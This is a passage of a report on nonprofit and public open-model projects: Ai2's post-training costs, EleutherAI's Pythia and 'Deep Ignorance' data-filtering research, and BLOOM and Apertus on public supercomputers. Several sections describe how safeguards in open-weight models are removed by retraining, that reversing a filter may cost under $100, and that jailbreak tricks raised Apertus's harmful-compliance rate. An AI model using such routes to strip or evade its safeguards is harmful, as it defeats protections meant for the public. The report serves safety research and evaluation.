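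Companies can use the same method on their private data without publishing anything. If they do, Ai2 and Goodfire will have made commercial models safer without building a competitive one. Goodfire's result does not yet show that this has happened. Large companies now use more complicated post-training, so the method may need changes to work on their newest models.

### Influence from far behind

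Lambert's farewell essay explains why he thinks Ai2 mattered even though its models were never among the best. He sees its best work as research infrastructure. Ai2 could not answer every interesting question about training, but by publishing complete recipes it let many other people investigate their own. When he visited a leading university, he heard graduate students say they were building on Olmo. He says open research also trains the next generation of scientists and supplies terms for discussing AI, such as RLVR. He also thinks the public needs experts who do not work for the companies that sell the technology.

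Other evidence supports the claim about infrastructure. Farhadi counted more than 300 released models and other items, with over 33 million downloads, though download counts are a weak measure because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. Research that depends on openness is stronger evidence. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses scaled-down versions of Olmo 3 among its test cases, and outside researchers have used Olmo to study gaps in medical knowledge and how much human writing a model reuses. LawZero also used Olmo in its experiments on open models.

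Ai2's effect on what the leading companies build is harder to show. They use RLVR, but they would very likely have used it anyway. Microsoft hired people away from Ai2, which suggests that it valued their skill at training models efficiently. That is a form of influence, but it meant Ai2 lost them. Lambert says he has often heard that people would not know about Ai2 without his writing, a claim he calls overblown but partly true. If he is right, some of the institute's influence depended on one employee with a popular newsletter, who has since left.

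### Post-training becomes expensive

For several years, a nonprofit that could not afford pretraining could still do good work by post-training someone else's model, as Ai2 did with Llama 3. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) warns that this approach is becoming less viable. He compares the state of post-training to that of pretraining at the start of 2023, when outsiders were losing the ability to keep up.

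He reproduces an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined compute among stages of model development. Between early 2024 and late 2026, pretraining falls from 67% to 7%, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. The exact shares are uncertain because the later figures are projections and neither company has published such a breakdown. Even so, the contrast with Olmo 3 is large, since Ai2 spent only nine of its 56 days on post-training.

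The main cause is that models now practise longer tasks. Lambert cites Microsoft's figures for one day of a production run, in which a typical attempt at a mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes and a typical attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 steps. The method needs many attempts at each task, so moving from mathematics to software multiplies the time by about 13 even if the number of tasks stays the same. Where no simple program can check the result, developers use another language model to grade it, which adds to the cost. Safety checks also add cost. OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring its models' reasoning at about 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

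This weakens one of the cheaper strategies for a safety group, which is to start from an open-weight model. Doing so still saves the cost of pretraining. But if most of a modern agent's ability comes from post-training, a group that changes how the model learns at that stage may have to repeat much of that expensive work. This would be less of a problem for a narrow guardrail than for a general agent, because the guardrail's builders can choose a few tasks that are quick to check.

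Lambert thinks the problem can be solved with enough funding and commitment, and he has started a nonprofit, Trillium Labs, to work on post-training. In his farewell essay, he wrote that fully open recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been, and that he would like to fix this but was not sure he could in 2026. He was most excited about medium-sized open models that complement frontier models by doing specific jobs at a lower price.

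*My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026) lists questions Lambert thinks researchers have neglected. One is how developers shape a model's personality, known as character training, and how this affects safety and trust. Others include how to build open practice environments for reinforcement learning, how to keep models from reasoning longer than necessary, and how to predict the results of a large reinforcement learning run from small ones.

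Predicting large runs from small ones may be the most valuable of these for groups without much money. Pretraining became easier to study once researchers could forecast a big model's performance from cheap ones, as Ai2 did with Olmicro. If Trillium or anyone else learns to forecast reinforcement learning results as reliably, a small laboratory could test a safer training method for thousands of dollars and give a company good reason to try it at full scale. Checking the forecasts will take some large runs, so a new nonprofit will need either a generous donor or a company willing to share its results.

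## EleutherAI: research models on donated computing

EleutherAI is a small nonprofit institute that builds language models for other researchers to study. Unlike Ai2, which had Paul Allen, it had no founding donor. In July 2020 Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a server on Discord, a chat platform, for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. OpenAI had announced the model but let developers use it only through an online service (InfoQ, 2021). Most of the volunteers had day jobs or university courses, and they trained their models on chips that companies lent them.

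### Chips from Google and CoreWeave

Leahy already had free access to TPUs, Google's own AI chips, through a Google programme for researchers. The chips were plentiful but hard to use, because training a large model on them required an obscure software library called Mesh TensorFlow, which the volunteers came to hate. They used it to train two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They thought of these as practice and left them on hard drives for months before releasing them in March 2021. To their surprise, people downloaded the models more than 100,000 times.

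By then Google had a better library, JAX, and in June 2021 the group used it to train GPT-J on spare TPUs. GPT-J had 6 billion parameters and performed about as well as the similarly sized version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

For a larger model, the group turned to CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs. In January 2021, EleutherAI announced that CoreWeave would supply enough GPUs, free of charge, to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. In return, the volunteers promised to thank CoreWeave prominently. They also promised to publish the weights and make a compressed version that would be cheaper to run, both of which they had already planned to do.

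Then a worldwide chip shortage delayed the hardware until the second half of 2021. By then the group's software could handle models with 175 billion parameters, but the model the group trained, GPT-NeoX-20B, had 20 billion. The run crashed more than once because the group forgot to clear the checkpoint disk and it filled up. Training on 400 billion tokens took about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 15% of the compute used for GPT-3. On today's H100 chips, at the rate and price in the first worked example, the same run would cost about $67,000.

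CoreWeave gained customers from the arrangement. When EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, CoreWeave and a start-up called Anlatan were already selling access to it through a service, GooseAI, which CoreWeave advertised as up to 70% cheaper than OpenAI's. Businesses such as the text game AI Dungeon also paid CoreWeave to run GPT-J, which the volunteers had trained on Google's TPU chips. Google benefited less directly, since its programme expects researchers to publish their results and send feedback, and GPT-J came with free code that anyone could use to train models on TPUs.

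### From volunteers to staff

After GPT-NeoX-20B, the group almost stopped working. Leahy left to found Conjecture, an AI safety company. Gao and Ben Wang, who had worked on GPT-J, joined OpenAI, and most of the people who knew how to train image models went to the start-up Stability AI. Access to free chips had not persuaded them to stay. EleutherAI later said it had been teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for nothing.

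The volunteers had also lost their original reason for building large models, which was to give researchers such models to study, because other organisations were now providing them. In February 2022 GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest language model that anyone could freely download. By the end of the year it was tied for sixth largest, and the largest was the size of GPT-3. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B are now of historical interest. Ai2 trained Olmo 3, which is only somewhat larger than GPT-NeoX-20B, on nearly 14 times as many tokens.

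Stella Biderman, one of the group's leading members, had offers from companies but spent the summer of 2022 planning a nonprofit institute. EleutherAI became one in early 2023. The NonProfit Times reported that donations and grants would let more than 20 contributors work full time.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that a venture capitalist offered to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, over 30 times its annual budget, if it gave up its charitable status. Biderman declined, but foundations still ask her how they can know that EleutherAI won't "pull an OpenAI".

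### Pythia

No longer trying to build ever larger models, EleutherAI released Pythia in December 2022, a set of models ranging from tens of millions to about 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained every model on the same data in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each. Researchers can therefore look up exactly what data a model had been trained on by any checkpoint, and compare it with a larger or smaller model trained on the same data.

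Language models sometimes memorise passages word for word, which is a problem if a passage contains somebody's private details. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman et al., 2023) used the Pythia models to test whether a developer could use a cheaper model to predict which passages a large one will memorise, before paying to train it. The researchers showed each Pythia model 32 tokens from its training data and checked whether it reproduced the next 32.

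The small models predicted only part of what the largest one memorised. The largest had usually memorised the same passages as the small ones, but also many that they had not. Early checkpoints of the large model were better predictors than finished small models. Finding this out required checkpoints and models of different sizes, because testing a single finished model shows what it has memorised but not when, or whether a smaller model would have memorised it too. In another Pythia experiment, which used the fixed order of the data, a passage's position in training made little difference to whether the model memorised it, so a developer can't protect private text by putting it early in training.

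Researchers took up Pythia quickly. EleutherAI had offered the checkpoints of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked but received no serious requests. Within a week of Pythia's release, two papers had cited it and a dozen people had written to say they were excited about it. Ai2 was still building on the idea in late 2026 with Olmicro. EleutherAI counts more than 100 million downloads across all its models.

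EleutherAI has since repeated some of the smaller runs with different random starting points, in a collection called *PolyPythias*. The repeats help researchers judge whether a difference in behavior between two models came from a change in training or from chance.

### Deep Ignorance

Developers usually make a model safer after pretraining by training it to refuse dangerous requests. This works poorly for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train the refusals away. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the alternative of keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. The team came from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

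EleutherAI researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The models had the same design as one of the Pythia models and differed only in their data. For some, software removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. For others, a small language model reviewed the documents flagged this way and restored the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents.

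To avoid working with dangerous material, the researchers tested the models on harmless biology questions that stand in for it. In one version of the test, a model chose among four answers, and in the other, it rated each answer without seeing the rest. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Filter | Stand-in test, choosing | Stand-in test, rating | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
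| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list, then review | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering lowered the models' scores on the harder version of the test to the level of random guessing and did not clearly harm their general ability. The small rise in the last row is probably noise or a side effect of the replacement documents.

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering the data added 0.83% to the training compute. It added a larger share of chip time, about 13%, presumably because the filtering software left the chips idle much of the time. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 GPU-hours, while one training run would take about 22,000 GPU-hours at the rate in the first worked example. The filtering still comes to less than $6,000, and the same filtered data can be used to train many models.

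### Undoing the filter

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them for up to 10,000 more steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Retraining on harmless encyclopaedia articles broke those other protections but did not teach the filtered models the missing material.

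Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing needed to reverse the safeguard would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had already conceded that anyone able to retrain a model for 100 steps could probably manage thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good data, since the stand-in datasets and tests alone cost over $200,000 to make. That obstacle would disappear if someone shared a good dataset.

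Filtering also did not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered ones. Circuit breaking, a second method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped prevent this. But no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied passages together.

The experiment tested only text models of one size that had not been trained as assistants. They were also weaker than other open models of their size. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Other teams that filtered out toxic text found that their models sometimes became easier to misuse. The experiment gives only partial support to LawZero's plan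 to prevent unwanted goals by changing the pretraining data, because a goal is more like a tendency than a fact.

### Filtering at the companies

Large developers were already filtering their data when *Deep Ignorance* appeared. OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model released that same month, quoted in Fortune (2025), describes using filters from an earlier model to remove harmful content, especially on biosecurity, from the pretraining data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, January 2026) reported that most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering for safety.

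The companies have published little about how well it works. O'Brien and colleagues found no developer that said exactly what it removed, how, or with what effect. Biderman told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining for competitive and copyright reasons. EleutherAI publicly measured something companies were doing in private and provided models that others can use to check the measurement.

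Some company researchers have since worked on the method in public, including Neil Rathi, who is at Anthropic and Stanford, and Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The AI company Thinking Machines cites both papers in *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, which offers money for better filters. This is good evidence that *Deep Ignorance* influenced research, but no company has said that it changed a released model because of the paper.

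About a year later, O'Brien, the study's lead author, wrote that he could have made the risks of open-weight models clearer when presenting this line of work, and that he wanted to use the experience as a case study in how well-meant safety research can do harm. Such research could, for example, give a developer an excuse to release a model whose safeguard costs less than $100 to remove.

### From small models to large ones

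A company deciding whether to filter a frontier model's training data needs to know whether results at 6.9 billion parameters still hold at hundreds of billions. Three teams have studied how the effects of filtering change with model size. Two used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The third, Maiwald and colleagues, removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models. Some makers of open biological models already exclude viral data as a safeguard.

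Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, taking out either whole documents or only the medical words and phrases within them. Removing words and phrases left the largest model only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. The effect of removing whole documents was much weaker, equivalent to training with about a thirtieth of the compute. Both effects grew with model size. Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in protein models with up to 3 billion parameters. As models grow, unfiltered ones improve at the sensitive subject much faster than filtered ones.

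It is less clear whether filtering becomes harder to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) counted how many tokens of medical text a filtered model had to be trained on to catch up with an unfiltered one. They also tried adding active suppression. Every 50 steps, they adjusted the model's parameters to make some of the removed medical text less likely, the reverse of normal training.

| Parameters | Tokens to catch up, filtering only | Tokens to catch up, filtering and suppression |
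|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 2,090,000 |

With filtering alone, larger models need slightly fewer tokens to catch up. Each token takes more compute in a larger model, so the compute needed to catch up still rises about sevenfold from the smallest model to the largest. Pretraining compute rises more than 80-fold over the same range, so the protection gets weaker with size relative to the compute used to build the model. Maiwald and colleagues also found that the cost of recovery rose with size, but it was still only about $80 for their largest model.

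Suppression looks more promising. At the largest size, it multiplied the retraining needed by 20 and barely affected the model's general performance. Glarou and Jaggi caution that the trend may not continue in larger models.

All three teams worked with models smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, and Grok 4's training run used about 16,000 times as much compute as one of the *Deep Ignorance* runs. The trends could change at that scale. A 7-billion-parameter model usually doesn't know a fact it has never read, but a much more capable model might work it out from the general science it was allowed to learn. Filtering could also reduce a large model's abilities more than a small one's. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) studied filters that remove low-quality text and found that, with enough compute, large models do best with no filter, because they can learn even from poor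 data. Safety filters remove different material, so this result may not apply directly to them.

Failures on small models probably carry over to large ones better than successes do. A filter that cannot stop a small model from using a passage in its prompt will not stop a large one, which uses its prompt better. The finding that filtering keeps a small model from learning the removed material is less certain to hold for large models, because it depends partly on how little the small model can infer. Small models are also good for comparing methods and for testing whether a change in the data causes a change in behaviour, since they take little computing to train and researchers can repeat the run. They are of little use for studying abilities they lack. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because their models were too weak to show any dangerous ability, and studying long-term planning or deception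 would raise the same difficulty.

EleutherAI's researchers wanted to measure how the effects of filtering change with scale, but they lacked the compute. Pretraining a model like the larger version of Olmo 3 costs about $2 million, and a fair comparison needs one run with the filter and one without. Ai2 has published everything about its unfiltered run, so EleutherAI could in principle pay only for the filtered one, but that would still take about 70% of its yearly income.

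### Fifteen staff and $2.8 million

Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*, a profile in a directory of nonprofits, lists EleutherAI's annual revenue as $2.8 million and its assets as $845,000. If EleutherAI spent as much as it took in, those assets would cover less than four months of spending. Its funders in early 2025 included Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Omidyar Network, and the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI.

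EleutherAI now has about a dozen regular volunteers and 15 full- and part-time staff, fewer than the 20 or more it hoped to employ full time in 2023. According to its *Staff* page, one team works on datasets, training software and evaluation, and another works on interpretability and safety. The first maintains the Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for testing language models, and the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed training text. The second studies deception and flattery in models, and safeguards that survive retraining. EleutherAI also runs a programme with the safety group FAR.AI to help others work on pretraining safer open-weight models.

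EleutherAI still depends on other organizations' chips. For *Deep Ignorance*, the team developed its filters on GPUs donated by CoreWeave, and the retraining tests ran on Isambard, a British public supercomputer. Keeping staff is as hard as it was in 2022. Biderman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that her employees' pay triples or quadruples when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google hires them.

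## BLOOM and Apertus: models trained on public supercomputers

Governments own thousands of AI chips in supercomputers they built for science, and universities and nonprofits can often use them for free. Ai2 and EleutherAI have both done part of their work on such machines. Two other groups trained their largest models entirely on them. BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained BLOOM in France in 2022, and Swiss universities trained Apertus in 2025.

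### How researchers get computing time

Supercomputing centres award time much as research councils award grants. A team writes a proposal describing its scientific question, its software and the number of GPU-hours it needs. It usually has to show from small trials that the software runs efficiently on the machine. The centre's engineers check that the plan is feasible, and outside scientists judge whether the research is worthwhile. A successful team receives a compute allocation, a fixed number of GPU-hours to use within a set period, often a year or less. Unused hours normally expire, and a team that runs out has to apply again.

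Even with an allocation, a team may have to wait for chips. It submits each piece of work as a job, and scheduling software starts the job when enough chips are available. Centres also limit how long one job can run, so a training run that takes months has to be split into a long chain of jobs. On Alps, the Swiss machine that trained Apertus, each job queued the next one after starting properly, according to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). A few minutes before the time limit, it saved a checkpoint and stopped. The centre also set aside a group of chips for large jobs, with some spares, so that the run could restart quickly after a crash.

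This system works well for one planned training run because the team can calculate the GPU-hours in advance from the number of parameters and tokens, reviewers can check the calculation, and the run has an end date. Trial and error is much harder to describe in a proposal, yet it takes most of the compute. If a public project divided its research compute as OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai did, an allocation of 1 million GPU-hours would leave only 100,000 to 230,000 for the final run.

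A scientific allocation is even less suitable for running a public chatbot, which needs chips at all hours for as long as people use it. The scheduler assigns chips to one job and then to somebody else's. Most centres also grant time for research and do not let teams use it to run a permanent service.

Sharing a machine causes smaller problems too. For a later version of Apertus, the team had to collect images from a very large number of websites, some of them on security blocklists. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) explains that repeated attempts to reach blocked sites could have led other networks to block Alps' shared internet address, cutting off scientists on other projects. One raw dataset took up about 700 terabytes of shared storage, so the team had to compress it early and filter it in place.

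### BLOOM

The start-up Hugging Face and French public research bodies organised BigScience, a year-long workshop. More than a thousand people signed up, most of them volunteers, and *BLOOM* (2022) credits hundreds of researchers with creating the model. France's research agencies gave the project a compute grant worth an estimated €3 million on Jean Zay, a state-funded supercomputer near Paris.

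BigScience's designers chose BLOOM's size to fit their computing grant. They planned for a million GPU-hours and settled on 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. BigScience trained the model on 366 billion tokens in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Training took three and a half months on 384 Nvidia A100 chips and used about 1.08 million GPU-hours. By the usual rule, the training compute comes to 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth more than GPT-3 used. The same work would cost about $540,000 on today's H100 chips at the rate and price in the first worked example.

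The final run went smoothly. One or two chips failed in a typical week, but the team had spare machines ready and saved a checkpoint every three hours, so it lost little work. In an earlier trial, BigScience had tried to train a model with 104 billion parameters on Jean Zay's older chips, but the calculations became unstable and the model never recovered. The designers suspected the older chips' number format, which cannot hold very large values, so they switched to the A100, which supports a format that can. Without the trial, they might have discovered the problem in the middle of the final run.

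Their main mistake was to make the model too large for the amount of text. In March 2022, the month BLOOM's training began, researchers at Google's DeepMind reported that a model should see roughly 20 tokens per parameter to make the best use of a fixed amount of compute. BLOOM saw about two. If D is the number of tokens and N the number of parameters, setting D = 20N in the usual rule gives

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

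For 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, the optimal model has about 57 billion parameters and is trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. With the same compute, BigScience could have trained a model a third the size on three times as much text, and it would probably have been better and certainly cheaper to run. But the run was already under way when the finding appeared. The team extended training by 25 billion tokens of repeated text, which made little difference to the ratio of tokens to parameters.

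*BLOOM* describes the model's performance as competitive, and that performance improved after further training on examples of many tasks. In English, the model did about as well as the original GPT-3, which was then two years old, but much worse than newer commercial models such as OpenAI's InstructGPT. Its advantages were that anyone could download it and that it covered languages that companies had mostly ignored.

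BigScience's members argued that working at this scale produced results no single research group could have achieved and let people from more varied backgrounds contribute. That seems fair, but a workshop with an end date does not keep a team together, and BLOOM had no successor of similar ambition. The most durable results came from offshoots, including BigCode, which assembled a large collection of openly licensed code that the Apertus team later used for training.

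### Six million GPU-hours on Alps

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, lead the Apertus project with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs the Alps supercomputer. Alps has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with a processor of the same generation as the H100. In September 2025 the team released two Apertus models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens. The team trained the larger model on 2,048 chips at first and later on 4,096, more than a third of the machine.

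| | BLOOM (2022) | Apertus 70B (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 A100 | 2,048 to 4,096 GH200 |
| Tokens | 366 billion | 15 trillion |
| GPU-hours | 1.1 million | about 6 million |
| FLOP | 3.9 × 10^23 | 6.7 × 10^24 |
| Largest known company run at the time | 2.5 × 10^24 (Google's PaLM) | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) |
| Company run compared with public run | 6 times larger | 74 times larger |

In three years, the compute behind the leading public model grew 17-fold, yet the gap to the companies became more than ten times wider.

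At $2 per GPU-hour, the main run's 6 million GPU-hours would have cost $12 million. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say this count is an underenestimate because it leaves out crashes, downtime and slow early stretches. They think another team with working software could repeat the run in about 90 days on 4,096 chips, including overheads. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, or nearly $18 million, so anyone budgeting for such a run should add almost 50% to the calculated figure.

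Taxpayers covered the cost. EPFL's *Apertus* launch page says CSCS contributed over 10 million GPU-hours to Apertus and to research on models for particular fields, and the ETH Board, which oversees the federal institutes, provided further funding. The GPU-hours alone would be worth more than $20 million at the same price.

The first version of Apertus had three leaders and a core team of 17, with dozens of other contributors from universities and the computing centre. The centre's engineers traced slowdowns to a bug in Nvidia's driver, patched an operating system fault that crashed machines, and moved data to faster storage. A small nonprofit would struggle to pay for this work. Only six of the original 17 were in the next version's core team of 23, though some of the others still contributed. Universities lose people when doctorates and contracts end, even if no company hires them away.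 The project is also partly meant to train people. SATW's *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss academy of engineering sciences, points out that few students elsewhere get to work on a modern AI model during their degrees.

### Copyright and personal data

Most developers collect text from the web without asking the owners. Many websites publish a file called robots.txt that lists which automated programs, or crawlers, may copy their pages, and since 2023 many owners have used it to block AI companies. But pages copied in 2015 remain in the public archives that developers train on, even if their owners block AI crawlers today.

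The Apertus team also applied site owners' current wishes to old copies of their sites. It checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of up to two million of the largest sites, and if a site blocked crawlers, the team removed its text from archives going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. The team treated a site's text as usable if the site had no such file, so it honored objections without asking owners for permission.

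Software replaced some personal data (email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers) with markers, but it left names and life stories in place because no simple pattern can find them.

The team also changed the training objective to keep the model from memorizing passages. Under the "goldfish" method, the model skips about 2% of the tokens during training. A formula decides whether to skip each token based on the 50 tokens before it, so the model skips the same tokens each time a passage appears and never learns the complete wording. To test this, the researchers planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data up to 128 times. When they gave the finished models the start of a passage, the continuations were no closer to the original than those for books the models had never seen.

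People can still ask for their data to be removed after release. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* page, the team updates its filters in response, publishes new weights at least twice a year, and advises users to replace their copies every six months. Users can ignore this advice, which is an unavoidable weakness of any open-weight model.

### Scores at release

The table compares the 70-billion-parameter Apertus with two open-weight models of similar size, both about a year old at the time, and with Ai2's smaller OLMo 2. The scores are percentages from the Apertus team's own tests.

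| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Qwen 2.5 72B (Alibaba) | OLMo 2 32B (Ai2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 | 77.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 | 44.3 |
| MBPP (programming) | 47.0 | 75.6 | 74.6 | 41.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.6 | 59.6 | 46.9 | 35.0 |
| Everyday reasoning in 31 languages | 55.3 | 53.8 | 51.5 | 53.0 |
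| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 | 62.2 |

Apertus, whose training data was about 40% non-English, did best on the multilingual test. It also beat Llama at translating between German and Romansh, Switzerland's smallest official language. But Llama did better on questions about Switzerland, and both commercial models were far ahead in mathematics, programming and science.

People who work with Apertus disagree about how far it is behind the leading models. Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, told the Swiss IT company ti&m in an interview that fully open models are a few months behind open-weight ones, and that open-weight models are a few months behind the frontier. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss firm that builds products on Apertus, thinks the first version was about two years behind the best American models at release. The table fits Magnolfi's estimate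 better, since year-old open-weight models beat Apertus by wide margins.

### More compute than DeepSeek-R1

Lack of compute explains less of this gap than one might expect. Training the larger Apertus model took 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the 4 × 10^24 that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1, released eight months earlier. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, while Apertus scored 30.6% on a somewhat different selection of the questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

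Some of the difference comes from technique. DeepSeek used large-scale reinforcement learning and a mixture of experts, which stores much more knowledge for the same training compute. The Swiss researchers had looked into mixtures of experts but had not tested them enough to risk using one in the main run, and they trained the first Apertus without reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

The larger model also gained surprisingly little from its size. Before post-training, it averaged 58.9% on tests of factual knowledge, against 56.9% for the small model, although it used about nine times as much compute. The researchers' main explanation for a related oddity late in the run is that they had set the learning rate too low. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The best value depends on a model's size, and the researchers write that the project's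 tight schedule kept them from working it out or trying several values at full scale.

In a small-scale test, a 7-billion-parameter model with the Apertus design matched OLMo 2's training progress with 30% fewer tokens. But the full-size Apertus scored lower than OLMo 2 on most English tests, despite using about six times as much compute. A company would probably have run more trials at intermediate sizes before the full run. Public supercomputers can supply the chips to train a large model, but a project also needs time and spare compute to learn how to train it.

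The rules on data probably mattered less. OLMo 2 also trained on published data, so openness alone cannot explain the gap. The copyright filter removed less than a tenth of the text, though that text may have been better than average, since newspapers and publishers have strong reasons to block AI crawlers. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which built on Apertus, told Swissinfo that giving up some data does affect a fully open model's performance.

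### Safety, openness and independence

Apertus combines several public aims, and only some of them concern safety. Publishing the weights, data, code and checkpoints makes the model open. The copyright and privacy rules protect the people who wrote the training text. Training in Switzerland, covering its languages and letting public bodies run the model on their own machines support national independence.

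Three features do concern safety. Before pretraining, the team removed the 5% of web documents that a classifier rated most toxic in each of nine languages. After training, it tested the model on harmful requests, including some about weapons and medical disinformation. It also trained the model to follow a charter of 11 articles. One requires that humans keep ultimate control and that the AI express no interests of its own, including self-preservation or power-seeking.

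The researchers gave the charter to another language model, which rated possible answers to controversial questions from 1 to 9. They then trained Apertus towards the higher-rated answers. They also asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. Averaged across the articles, 97% of those who took a side agreed. This suggests that the articles are uncontroversial, but a survey cannot measure whether the model follows them in important cases.

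Apertus's safety results were ordinary. On HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, the large Apertus model scored 31.9%, where lower is better. Llama 3.3 scored 38.8%, OLMo 2 22.5% and Qwen 2.5 10.6%. Apertus scored 10.3% on direct requests and did worse on those that used a trick to get around its training. The researchers chose not to defend against such tricks because retraining could undo the defence. They leave this to the guardrails of whoever offers the model to the public.

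Apertus is therefore not a safety-first system in the usual sense. But its developers accepted a less capable model to respect authors' wishes, and a public institution could make the same kind of sacrifice for safety.

Apertus's independence also has limits. Nvidia supplied the chips and Hewlett Packard Enterprise the supercomputer. The software that splits text into tokens came from the French company Mistral, and the model used to judge answers against the Swiss charter was Alibaba's Qwen 3. Still, Switzerland has gained a model that no foreign company can withdraw or change, and people who know how to build another.

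### Apertus 1.5 and its users

The Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, as Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) announced. Instead of starting again, the team trained the existing small model on 4 trillion more tokens and the large one on 2 trillion more. The large model's extra training was about an eighth of its original pretraining, or roughly $1.5 million of chip time at the first version's training speed. Upgrades like this need much smaller allocations of computing time than new models do.

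The new version can take images and audio as input, handle four times as much text, and reason before it answers. Reasoning raises the small model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. Training included reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method Ai2 named. Xu and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter model follows instructions better than all the models they compared it with, including open-weight ones. That model also went through a final stage of charter training, which the larger model did not.

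Outside testers still found a large gap between Apertus and commercial models. The Zurich agency Liip runs a chatbot that answers questions about the city, and it has tested versions built on Apertus and on a commercial model. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* reports that the Apertus version improved from 40% to 59% on one of its quality measures, while the commercial version went from 70% to 87% after switching to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The gap therefore narrowed by only two percentage points, from 30 to 28.

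Apertus has real users, though it is hard to say how many. Ibrahim (2026), in *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports more than four million downloads, at least 70 known deployments and over a hundred derived models. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate administrative documents, including personal files from its migration office that the canton does not want to send to a foreign company. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that Bajour, a Basel newsroom, uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. AI Singapore chose it as a base for a Southeast Asian model because researchers can see exactly what went into it. Liip, however, had not used it in any client project by September 2026.

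These users chose Apertus for translation, privacy or transparency, and the project's leaders say that is what it is meant for. "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies," says Imanol Schlag, who leads the project with Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut.

Whoever hosts the model pays to run it. The published instructions for the large version call for four GPUs, so keeping one copy available all year would take about 35,000 GPU-hours, or about $70,000 at $2 an hour, which a canton can easily afford. For people who don't want to host the model, Public AI offers a free chatbot. Unlike Ticino, that service depends on donors, having relied on clusters lent by public and commercial partners.

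When the model runs elsewhere, its developers also lack the evidence companies get every day of how people use their models. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Swiss privacy company Proton agreed to share feedback that users of its assistant Lumo volunteer.

The next new model, Apertus 2.0, should arrive in 2027. Jaggi had earlier expected a mixture-of-experts model towards the end of 2026. Apertus 2.0 will need another large share of Alps, leaving fewer GPU-hours for climate scientists and physicists. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's community work, admits that people already disagree about how much public computing Apertus should get.

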